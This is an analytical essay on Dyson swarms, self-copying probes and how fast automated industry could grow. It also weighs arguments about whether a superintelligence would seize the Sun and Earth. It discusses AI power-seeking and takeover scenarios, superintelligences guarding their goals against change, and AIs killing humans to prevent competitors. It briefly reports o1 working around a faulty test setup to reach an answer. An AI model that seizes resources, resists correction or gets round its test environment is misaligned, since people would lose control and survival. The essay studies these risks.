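Proposals for building a swarm around the Sun rely on factories that build more factories, because no fixed number of factories could build it in a reasonable time.

If a 1,000-tonne automated factory on Mercury built a copy of itself in a year, and every copy did the same, there would be about 1,000 factories after 10 years and a million after 20. After 58 years they would contain as much matter as the planet, although ten years earlier they would have used only a thousandth of it. Starting with 1,000 factories instead of one would save only ten years. The copying time matters far more, because doubling it to two years would double the total time to 116 years.

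A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that copies itself from the material it finds at its destination. Robert Freitas published a detailed design in 1980. The self-copying part of his probe weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to reproduce, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. Natural replicators can be far lighter. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can use sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

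### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how soon humanity could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The launches would need the power of a Dyson swarm, which they proposed to build from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and to automate any task they can perform.

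The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These power electromagnetic launchers that throw rock into space, where automated factories turn it into thin mirrors and the engines that the mirrors heat. The new collectors beam power back to the planet to lift more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg made four main assumptions about this loop:

- A third of the sunlight that a collector catches reaches Mercury as usable power.
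- A tenth of that power lifts rock, at nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into refining or to waste.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.
- Five years pass between lifting the rock and having a working collector in the right orbit.

On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years, and most of the planet disappears in the last four.

The same figures imply that a collector supplies as much energy as it took to make in about 2.7 days. At Mercury's average distance from the Sun, a square metre receives about 9,000 watts of sunlight, which yields 3,000 watts of usable power. A square metre of mirror weighs 3.9 kilograms, and the launchers have to lift 7.8 kilograms of rock to make it. Lifting and refining that much rock takes about 710 megajoules.

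The swarm still takes eight or nine months to double in the later stages because of the five-year delay. Halving that delay would make growth about 75 per cent faster, while halving the energy needed per kilogram would make it only about 12 per cent faster.

The project's own waste heat looks like a bigger problem than cooling Mercury's core, the difficulty Armstrong and Sandberg mention. In the final year, the project would use about 6 × 10^23 watts. If even 1 per cent of that became heat on the planet, the surface would have to reach about 6,000 K to radiate it away, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Nearly all the refining would therefore have to happen in orbit. The rock could carry off the remaining heat if it left the planet about 900 degrees hotter than it started, though the launchers would then have to handle material close to melting.

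A slower or smaller project would avoid this. At the 5 grams per square metre that Garrett assumes for thin film, a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Processors and engines would add mass, but taking apart a whole planet may be unnecessary.

### How fast could industry double?

The Mercury plan relies on industry that needs no human workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such industry could grow on Earth with existing production methods. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work at a competitive cost, including controlling robots. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30 an hour of human labour and worked around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

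His calculation uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He combines these with data on equipment to work out how long the industries would take to duplicate themselves, including the robots and chips that replace workers, and gets roughly a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because a new factory is useless without workers to run it.

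*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from Binder's more technical series, describes the result as in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation. These include Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 work for Forethought on an industrial explosion.

Energy also limits how fast an economy can grow, because a power source takes time to generate as much energy as was used to build it. With exponential growth, the economy's doubling time is at least 0.69 times this energy payback time. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* puts the payback time of present utility-scale solar power at about 1.6 years, including the whole supply chain, so an economy that ran on it would need at least 1.1 years to double. Most of a solar panel's material is there to help it survive decades outdoors. Thin panels built to last a single year could have a payback time of about ten days, even with storage and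 1,000 kilometres of power lines.

| What grows | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Automated economy, 2017 US methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| The same, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| The same, without fossil fuels, at today's production costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Thin solar panels, power lines, storage and the factories that make them | 16 days |

The last row covers only the energy system. Binder thinks robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, could limit growth more. Some materials would also start to run short on Earth. Building enough of his panels to reach around 100 terawatts, about five times humanity's present power use, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains more iodine, though, and other designs might not need caesium.

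Of the possible bottlenecks, Binder's commenters press him hardest on advanced chips. One doubts that extra spending could rapidly expand such a complex industry. Binder replies that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could start building chip factories earlier and build more of them, though he admits he has not investigated the question in detail. His growth calculation also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries. In his model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two to double again.

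The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises an earlier set of growth models. In the simplest, growth fades if capital has even slightly diminishing returns. More elaborate versions predict explosive growth despite diminishing returns, if research keeps producing enough new ideas to offset them. The essay argues that it probably won't, citing evidence that research productivity halves every 13 years. It also argues that production can't run far ahead of what people want to consume.

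The objection about research does little to weaken Binder's estimate, which assumes no new technology. The objection about consumption is a good reason to doubt that a human economy would reinvest nearly everything, but it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that owned the factories and wanted more computers for itself.

For Mercury, the most relevant question is how small a self-sufficient industry can be. A participant in the discussion of *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* expects that an independent industrial core would be much smaller than present-day manufacturing, but concedes that it would still be very big and hard to split off. On Mercury, such a core would have to wait for deliveries of any parts it couldn't make, which on Earth it could simply buy.

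The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, says the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

### Sending probes to other galaxies

With a finished swarm, launching probes to other galaxies would take surprisingly little time. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a self-copying payload of 30 grams and fixed launchers, such as magnetic coils, that turn half of their energy into motion. A probe needs no fuel to reach its speed, but it has to carry enough to stop at the other end:

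**launch mass = payload × e^(artanh(v/c) / u)**

Here v is the probe's speed, u is the effective exhaust speed of its rocket as a fraction of the speed of light, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a fission rocket, u is about 0.04. For a probe travelling at half the speed of light, artanh(v/c) is 0.55, so the exponent is about 13.8 and the probe must weigh a million times as much as its payload.

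| Rocket for stopping | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed to launch all probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

These times assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output. The last row also assumes that the expansion of the universe slows the probes relative to the most distant galaxies. With a 500-tonne payload like Freitas's, the launches would take about 750 to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still short compared with the journeys.

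Armstrong and Sandberg regard rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the plan. Halving the fission rocket's efficiency would make the probe about 300 times heavier. That would be tolerable, because launching all the fission probes would still take less energy than the Sun puts out in a week.

Dust could be much worse. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a grain weighing little more than a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

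**number = e^(distance × cross-section × density of dangerous grains)**

For the most distant galaxies this comes to about 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg raise to 40. If dangerous grains were ten times more common, the exponent would be ten times larger and the number would be about 7 × 10^14. The calculation also assumes that a probe can fold up to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. With that cross-section, 35 tonnes of uranium would form a rod about 18 kilometres long. Slower probes could be somewhat thicker, because fewer grains are dangerous to them.

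The probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from star to star, since the only drawback of a longer flight is the extra time. On arrival, each lands on an asteroid or planet, builds its own swarm and sends new probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations would be enough to reach almost every star within range. Even slow copying would add little to the travel time. Freitas's machine, which would double its numbers every 500 years, could make one probe for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars in 19,000 years. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years to cross the galaxy.

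### Why growth has to slow

An economy that doubled every year could go from using one star to using 2 × 10^20 in 67 years if it could reach them in time. But it can use only the stars its probes have reached. If the probes spread in all directions at a constant speed, they cover a sphere whose volume is proportional to the cube of its age, so its yearly growth rate is three divided by its age in years. The sphere grows by about 3 per cent a year when it is a century old and by 0.03 per cent a year after 10,000 years. At any age, the volume takes about a quarter of that age to double. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes this, however fast the probes fly.

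The expansion of the universe limits the total that could be gathered. In the long run, distances between far-apart galaxies will double about every 11 billion years. Measured in today's distances, a light signal sent now would cover roughly 8 billion light years in the first 11 billion years, 4 billion in the next 11 billion, then 2 billion, and so on, never exceeding 16 billion in total. A slower probe's range falls by a larger proportion than its speed, because expansion also slows the probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Probes launched at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 13 billion light years away, but at 50 per cent the limit is 4 billion.

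Bostrom's counts of reachable stars also rise with speed, from 6 × 10^18 at half the speed of light to 2 × 10^20 at 99 per cent. These figures match Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy counts if the average galaxy has about 50 billion stars. If the average galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, the totals would be 3 × 10^19 and 10^21. So the number of reachable stars is uncertain by a factor of about five even when the speed is known.

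Each year of delay puts roughly one more galaxy beyond the reach of the fastest probes, out of more than four billion. A civilization with no rivals could therefore prepare for a million years and lose only about 0.02 per cent of those galaxies.

It could lose far more to rivals. In 2021, Hanson and co-authors modeled civilizations that expand until they meet. If other civilizations stopped our expansion a billion light years away, we would have fewer than two million galaxies, about 2,300 times fewer than Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 emulated lives would fall to about 4 × 10^54.

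Nobody knows how far away the nearest rival is. According to *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, an informal forum post about a paper, advanced life may be extremely rare at first and then appear everywhere within a short time, unless the early arrivals block the later ones. In that case humanity would be early, and much of the universe might still be unclaimed.

### Looking for waste heat

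A working swarm can't hide its energy use completely, because it has to get rid of as much power as it absorbs. From a distance, its star looks dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. The wavelength at which the swarm is brightest depends on its temperature. The peak is at about 5 micrometres for a swarm at 600 K and about 29 micrometres for one at 100 K. Between 28 K and 5 K, the range that Garrett favours for computing, the peak is between 0.1 and 0.6 millimetres.

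The largest search he describes is Project Hephaistos, which in 2024 published a survey of five million stars. It combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with infrared measurements from the 2MASS and WISE surveys, and listed candidates with more infrared light than expected. Radio and infrared observations up to 2026 suggest that many of these are false alarms. A distant galaxy full of warm dust can lie almost directly behind a star, and its glow then looks like waste heat from the star. Such alignments are rare, but if they affected one star in a million, a survey of this size would still produce five false candidates.

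If further observations rule out all the candidates, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one in 1.7 million stars like those surveyed has a warm swarm large enough for the survey to detect. The Milky Way could still contain about 150,000 such swarms. The survey is much stronger evidence that no civilization has put warm swarms around most of the galaxy's stars, since even a small sample should have found some.

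Garrett's main complaint is that past searches mostly covered temperatures of about 100 to 600 K, where a swarm might support life like ours. But in 1985 Vyacheslav Slysh proposed looking for cold swarms, and other astronomers later searched old infrared data for objects as cold as 3 K.

At one frequency used by submillimetre telescopes, a 10 K swarm is 14 times brighter than a 30 K swarm of the same power, because the colder swarm needs a larger radiator and emits its energy at longer wavelengths. Garrett calculates that existing surveys of dust around nearby stars could reveal cold swarms giving off about 10^20 watts, roughly five million times humanity's power use. These swarms would be hard to tell from natural dust, but a swarm's large panels should emit a smoother spectrum than small grains, and Garrett proposes six tests that could help separate the two.

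Searches may have a second gap at the hot end. Garrett says astronomers have already searched this end well, but Curtis and colleagues expect swarms to run at temperatures from 100 K up to a maximum somewhere between 1,000 and 3,000 K. Wright's work on scarce building material also favours hot swarms close to their stars. A search that stops at 600 K would miss many of these hot swarms.

### What an empty sky can mean

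Astronomers have known for decades that the Galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have spread across it. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued from similar calculations that we are alone, because we have seen no probes. Vidal and colleagues reject this argument because hardly anyone has looked systematically. An estimated 5 to 300 tonnes of material falls to Earth from space each day, so a 30-gram probe could easily go unnoticed. Erosion and moving plates would probably have destroyed any artefacts on Earth more than four million years old.

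Armstrong and Sandberg extend the puzzle to other galaxies. Civilizations that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. If they set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could have reached us from 388 million. If that many galaxies could have sent us probes and none did, expanding civilizations are very rare. But we can't tell from this whether few civilizations exist or few of them expand.

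Even that conclusion needs some care, because people could only have evolved somewhere that nobody had already taken over. We would also get little warning of a fast expansion. If a civilization a billion light years away sent out probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light, its light would reach us only ten million years before the probes did. So we could see an empty sky even if large parts of the universe were already occupied.

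The simplest explanation is that intelligent life almost never arises. Another is that civilizations choose not to expand, but every one of them would have to make that choice and enforce it on all its members. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small religious group, or refugees from an oppressive government, could launch probes against the majority's wishes. The majority might then send its own probes to stop them. Civilizations might also destroy themselves before expanding, though the dangerous period between inventing the technology and launching the probes could be as short as a few decades.

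Other explanations allow for civilizations that exist and use a lot of resources. They may operate at low temperatures, or they may be sleeping until the universe cools, although Garrett notes that even a sleeping civilization would need some working machinery to maintain and guard itself. Probes already in the solar system could be silent because they were instructed to be. Curtis and colleagues' workshop also considered minds that hide by beaming their waste heat out of the plane of their galaxy, though this would make them somewhat less efficient. The participants thought other minds might advertise themselves to scare off competitors.

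Most of these explanations are compatible with Bostrom's claim about what a superintelligence could do. The main exception is that some unknown limit might prevent anyone from building self-copying probes or keeping them working long enough. Armstrong and Sandberg know of no physical reason for such a limit, and it would have to stop every species that tried. If it only prevented travel between stars, a civilization could still build a swarm around its own star.

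## Would a superintelligence want so much, and would it spare the Earth?

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would probably have a use for the stars, almost whatever its final goal. He builds on two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would tend to gather resources and protect themselves. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist.

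He argues that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that reaching them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and so many intelligent agents would pursue them. *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a blog post about a later paper, gives the example of an AI that wants to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The conjecture has nothing to do with land or energy, but the AI would probably want a great deal of "computronium", matter arranged to compute.

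That doesn't show how much it would want. If it found a proof on the first day, it might have no use for more computers. Bostrom needs a further argument, about what it would take to acquire more resources, to get from wanting more to wanting an unlimited amount.

### How slight gains could justify expansion

Bostrom concludes that expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources had little value to the agent, because the agent would have to supply only the first self-copying probe. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures show how small that value could be. Launching one of their 15-tonne fusion probes would take about 1.8 × 10^21 joules, the energy in three hours of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An agent that planned to live on that sunlight for a billion years would use one part in three trillion of its energy to launch the probe.

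Bostrom applies this to an agent that cares only about its home planet. The agent would not value computers elsewhere for their own sake, but they could help it find better uses for the planet's resources, and it could build defences from other material. Sending the probe would be worthwhile if these benefits improved the planet's prospects by more than one part in three trillion. That is a very low threshold, provided the probe itself poses no danger to the planet.

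Bostrom also considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still doubt whether it had counted correctly or met the specifications. It could keep checking and build more equipment to do so. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but he says the agent would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected value.

Bostrom's example works only if checking has no downside for the agent's goals, as he says himself. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, each check halves the remaining doubt, and each check has a one in 10^20 chance of damaging a paperclip. After 59 checks, the next one would do more harm than good on average, so the agent would stop. That many checks wouldn't require the resources of a second planet. A designer could create such a downside by penalising the agent for the resources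 it uses, although nobody knows how to give a superintelligence a goal that reliably works as intended.

Bostrom also argues that discounting need not limit expansion. Discounting makes resources in the far future worth almost nothing today, but it shrinks the present value of the resources needed to fetch them at the same rate. The resources used to launch a probe 100 million years from now are worth almost nothing today, so the launch is worthwhile if the gain is worth more at that time than the resources used.

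He allows for a constant factor between the two, and on long journeys that factor can decide whether the trip is worthwhile, because the agent uses resources at launch and benefits only on arrival. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a star ten years away loses only about a tenth of its value during the trip, so spreading from star to star would still be worthwhile. But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so the journey would take about three million years at 80 per cent of the speed of light. Given Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates of the resources a launch needs, that trip is worthwhile only if the discount rate is below about 0.002 per cent a year. An agent with an ordinary human discount rate could take over its own galaxy and stop there.

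### An agent that is indifferent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of catastrophe from AI. In its announcement, *New paper* (2015), MIRI described the paper as a study of strategies that tend to be useful for most possible ends.

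The model divides the universe into regions. The agent gives each region a score for what happens there and adds up the scores. Its actions in a region use some resources and may yield others, which it can use elsewhere. It chooses the feasible plan with the highest total score. The important case is a region where people might live but to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that the region's score is the same whatever happens there.

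Suppose the agent has 50 units of resources and earns one point for each unit it spends in region A. Region B holds another 100 units, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Stripping B uses 10 units. The agent scores 50 if it leaves B alone and 140 if it strips B, regardless of what B was like beforehand.

The agent strips the region only under certain conditions:

- Stripping it yields more than it costs, including the cost of overcoming anyone who resists.
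- The agent can use the proceeds somewhere it cares about.
- Extra resources would still raise its score there.
- It places no value on leaving the region as it was.

Once these conditions hold, the conclusion is nearly inevitable. But a proof of this kind can't show that real AI systems will meet the conditions, and most of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether they will. The walkthrough's writer was surprised that anyone had proved instrumental convergence even in a toy model, and became slightly more worried about AI as a result. Thorstad includes the paper among the power-seeking theorems he criticises.

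### Goals that can be met

Many goals don't call for unlimited resources, so a superintelligence might not seek them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, answered this objection in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). One of his answers is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another, because developers want systems that solve hard problems. He thinks that training for hard problems produces systems that don't give up easily.

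His example is OpenAI's o1 model. When a hacking challenge failed to start because of a fault in the testing software, o1 found another way to start it and got the answer. This is evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but very weak evidence about whether an AI would want a star.

Yudkowsky also argues that training would probably give an AI many goals. If it had a hundred, and only one of them always benefited from a little more energy, that one would be reason enough to enclose the Sun. This seems a serious problem for anyone relying on an AI to have modest goals, because all of its goals would have to be modest.

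His other technical argument is weaker. He argues that an agent that accepts any "good enough" outcome might build a second agent that maximises, since this would also be good enough. That is true, but the first agent would equally accept plans that don't involve building a maximiser. Once its goals are satisfied, it has no reason to expand but also no reason not to, so its behaviour could depend on which acceptable plan it found first.

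Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long. If a clip counts only when somebody might use it to hold paper, the AI has to leave some people and paper in the world. Petersen argues that a superintelligence would have to learn what its complex goals meant by making its beliefs and desires cohere, and that this process could lead it to behave ethically. He concedes that coherence may not be enough, since a perfectly consistent agent could aim to maximise suffering. Vague goals make it harder to predict how many resources a superintelligence would want, but the vagueness could increase that amount as easily as reduce it.

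### Expansion as a risk

An agent that sends out probes may create its own rivals. It couldn't supervise a colony a billion light years away, because exchanging a question and an answer would take at least two billion years. The colony might start with the same goals but later lose some through copying errors or redesign. For an agent that cares only about its home planet, even a tiny chance of creating a rival could outweigh a gain of one part in three trillion.

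*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) summarises a related 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip-maximising AI might hold back from seizing everything because it couldn't control the other AIs to which it delegated the work. Bostrom himself says that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it.

However, Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals from change, and a superintelligence could probably copy its goals with extremely few errors. Staying at home is also risky, because it leaves the resources for anyone who appears later. Which risk is greater depends on how reliably goals can be copied and how likely outside threats are, and nobody has good figures for either. An agent could also send out machines that only build defences.

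Bostrom exempts latecomers from his argument, but rivals can also increase an agent's demand for resources. An agent with rivals may have to seize resources quickly to survive, including some it would otherwise have no use for, whereas an agent alone in the universe would lose little by waiting a million years.

### Does usefulness predict behaviour?

Philosophers have tested the thesis by asking what agents would do if their desires were random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such agents would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open. He finds no bias towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

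Two doors can illustrate the preference for keeping options open. One leads to a single room and the other to three. If an agent ranks the four rooms at random, its favourite is behind the second door 75 per cent of the time. Resources can also open up more possibilities, but gathering them takes time and rules some things out. For example, an agent that wanted an untouched universe could not get it by converting the stars into computers.

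Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it helps predict what agents will do. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Bostrom's claim about a singleton concerns such an agent, so these criticisms weaken it less than they weaken predictions about AI systems in general.

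Bostrom's definition also leaves unclear what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis needs an account of this. If anything that raises the probability of success counts, the sixtieth check on the paperclips promotes the goal, but by so little that this may not help us predict what the agent will do. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that an AI could want power without wanting it strongly enough to destroy humanity. They note that states seek power but don't necessarily destroy every competitor, partly because states may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

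Bostrom is right that a singleton with an open-ended goal would have a reason to expand, and it could still have that reason if returns fell steeply. His claim that an "extremely wide range" of goals would lead to unlimited acquisition is less certain, because it requires that nothing in the agent's goals counts against expansion and that the gains from expanding, however small, outweigh the risks.

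### Three ways to lose the Earth

If a superintelligence did expand, it could make the Earth uninhabitable by taking its sunlight, taking its material or heating it. To spare the planet, it would have to give up something different in each case.

| What people would lose | What the superintelligence would gain | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output |
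| The planet's material | 6 × 10^24 kg | Half the mass of the four rocky planets |
| A cool surface | Up to about a year's head start | About one in four billion of the galaxies within reach |

If an AI enclosed the Sun with a swarm inside the Earth's orbit, and the swarm radiated its waste heat evenly in every direction, the Earth would still receive about as much energy as it does now. But that energy would arrive as infrared, which plants can't live on. The danger to the biosphere may therefore be the loss of visible light rather than the freezing that Soares expects in *But why would the AI kill us?*

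A swarm beyond the Earth's orbit needn't block any sunlight, but it could still overheat the planet. If its panels were at 300 K and radiated inward as well as outward, the Earth's average temperature would rise to at least 60 °C.

The Earth contains half the nearby rock, a much larger share than it receives of the Sun's light. Taking it apart would use about a week of the Sun's total output, which a finished swarm could easily supply. Whether a superintelligence would want the rock depends on the swarm's design. Mercury or the asteroids could provide enough material for a thin-film swarm at 300 K, but not for one at 12 K, which would need more than 130 Earths. Sparing the Earth would make little difference to a superintelligence that could reach 10^20 stars, but it might matter to one in a hurry that needed material nearby.

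Soares adds that the AI could burn living things for fuel. If all life on Earth amounts to about a trillion tonnes of dry matter, burning it would release about 2 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun puts out in a twenty-thousandth of a second. That energy would be worth having only very early on, before the AI had much equipment in space.

Waste heat from industry would probably threaten life on Earth before a Dyson sphere did. If industry's power use started at humanity's present level and doubled every year, its waste heat would warm the surface by three degrees within about eight years and bring it to the boiling point five or six years later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments on Soares's post that this is a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by about a month, rather than a year. If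 industry doubles every year, a year's delay sets an AI back as much as starting with half as many factories.

Keeping people alive would also take less energy than sparing the planet. Yudkowsky puts the power needed to run everyone's bodies at 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes far more. At the 100 kilowatts per person estimated earlier for a space habitat, eight billion people would need about two trillionths of the Sun's output. If 10^18 operations per second is enough to emulate one person, emulating all of them on ideal hardware would take about 24 megawatts. A superintelligence with a slight wish to keep humans alive might therefore boil the oceans and put the survivors in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as emulations, which many people would regard as death.

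### Why a low price might not be enough

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth with the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean that he will send you $77. A superintelligence that left a gap in its swarm to let sunlight reach the Earth would have slightly less energy for everything it wanted, so it would need some reason to leave one.

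This is a convincing reply to the argument from size. Some readers of the forum copy of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* objected to the analogy because Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million. If a superintelligence gave away the same share of its energy, that would be more than a million times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but humanity would still have to be one of the causes it chose. Another reader imagined a future AI asking why it should preserve an Earth for humans when it had thousands of later and more impressive predecessors to consider. Others answered that humans have a special place as the creators of AI, and that we already exist, so the AI can't avoid deciding what to do with us.

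Christiano thinks the debate should be about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, so even a faint preference for or against humans would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature or on respecting gods they don't believe in. He argues that minds formed by messy processes probably have many small preferences, some of which could concern the people who made them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, agreed with nearly all of this.

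Soares replies that making an AI care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as making it share all our values. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something resembling humans, but it might then build an improved imitation of us instead of keeping the originals.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reaches a similar view to Christiano's. He thinks the delay would probably reduce the resources an AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. This fits the calculation that a year's delay loses one galaxy out of more than four billion.

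A commenter argues that an AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give them a slight share of its resources. One galaxy may be a tiny fraction of the total, but it contains tens of billions of stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources when the choice arises. He admits that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not do this.

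The disagreement is about how much the last galaxy is worth to the AI. If the AI values every galaxy equally, it will spare the Earth only if it values humanity more than a whole galaxy of whatever it likes best, which takes more than slight concern. If each additional galaxy is worth less than the one before, the four-billionth may be worth almost nothing, and a faint preference for keeping people alive could outweigh it. Bostrom says steeply falling returns would not stop a superintelligence from expanding, but they could still save the Earth.

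However, an AI's slight preferences wouldn't necessarily be good for people. It might slightly prefer to turn the Earth into a perfect ecosystem without people, or to keep humans in a condition they would hate.

### Trading with a superintelligence

Humans might also survive by offering something in return. According to the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still get 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

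The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Cars made horses less useful, and owners stopped feeding many of them because their work was worth less than their hay. Likewise, an AI would gain from trading sunlight for human work only if humans could produce more with that sunlight than the AI's own machines could.

Thompson, an economist, is more optimistic. In his model, an AI that cares nothing for people wants zinc that they own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. It would rather steal than trade, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it trades if the threat of punishment is credible. If humans are too weak to punish it but can move to a rival AI, it still has to limit what it takes. If they can't leave, a patient AI takes only part of their output each year, because taking everything would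 reduce what they produce later. If the AI has no long-term stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to live, which would force it to pay in advance for anything extra. The worst outcome requires an impatient AI that humans can neither punish nor escape.

Thompson's argument depends on human output being worth more than the resources people use. Suppose people on a piece of land produce 100 units a year and the AI takes 50. If machines on the same land would produce 200, a patient AI has even more reason to replace the people, because it would collect the difference every year. The argument could hold while AI still depends on human labour and factories, but it gives little reason to expect safety once technology is as mature as Bostrom assumes. Bostrom also warns against relying on instrumental reasons for good behaviour, since an agent that cooperates because it benefits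 would stop when the benefit ended.

One reader complained that Yudkowsky's essay never compares the resources an AI would use up through violence with those it would give up through trade. That comparison matters most for an AI only slightly stronger than humanity. A much stronger one could either defeat people or guard them with a small share of its resources. Soares thinks it would kill humans partly to stop them from building a competitor. Shulman replies that even several superintelligent guards for every person would take far less than a trillionth of its resources.

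### Uncertainty and competition

A superintelligence couldn't be sure that nobody else was watching. It might meet others, who could hesitate to trust an agent that had destroyed its creators. Bostrom notes that it might also see a significant probability that it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence. Christiano suggests that humans who survive elsewhere could create such simulations and reward AIs that treat the humans in them well.

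An AI would lose so little by sparing the Earth that a small chance of a reward could be reason enough to do it. Suppose the AI saw a one in a million chance that someone would reward it with a thousandth of a universe like its own. The expected gain would be a billionth of a universe, about four times what it would lose from a year's delay. But the AI would also have to consider observers who wanted it not to spare the Earth, and one commenter compares the argument to Pascal's wager for that reason. Soares accepts that an AI might store human minds to sell to aliens but finds the more elaborate versions of the argument confused.

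Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. After adding deaths during the takeover, he guesses that a takeover by AIs acting against their developers' intentions would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of killing everyone. Christiano gives about even odds that a takeover would kill billions. Both men present these as rough guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". Any survivors would still have lost control of their future.

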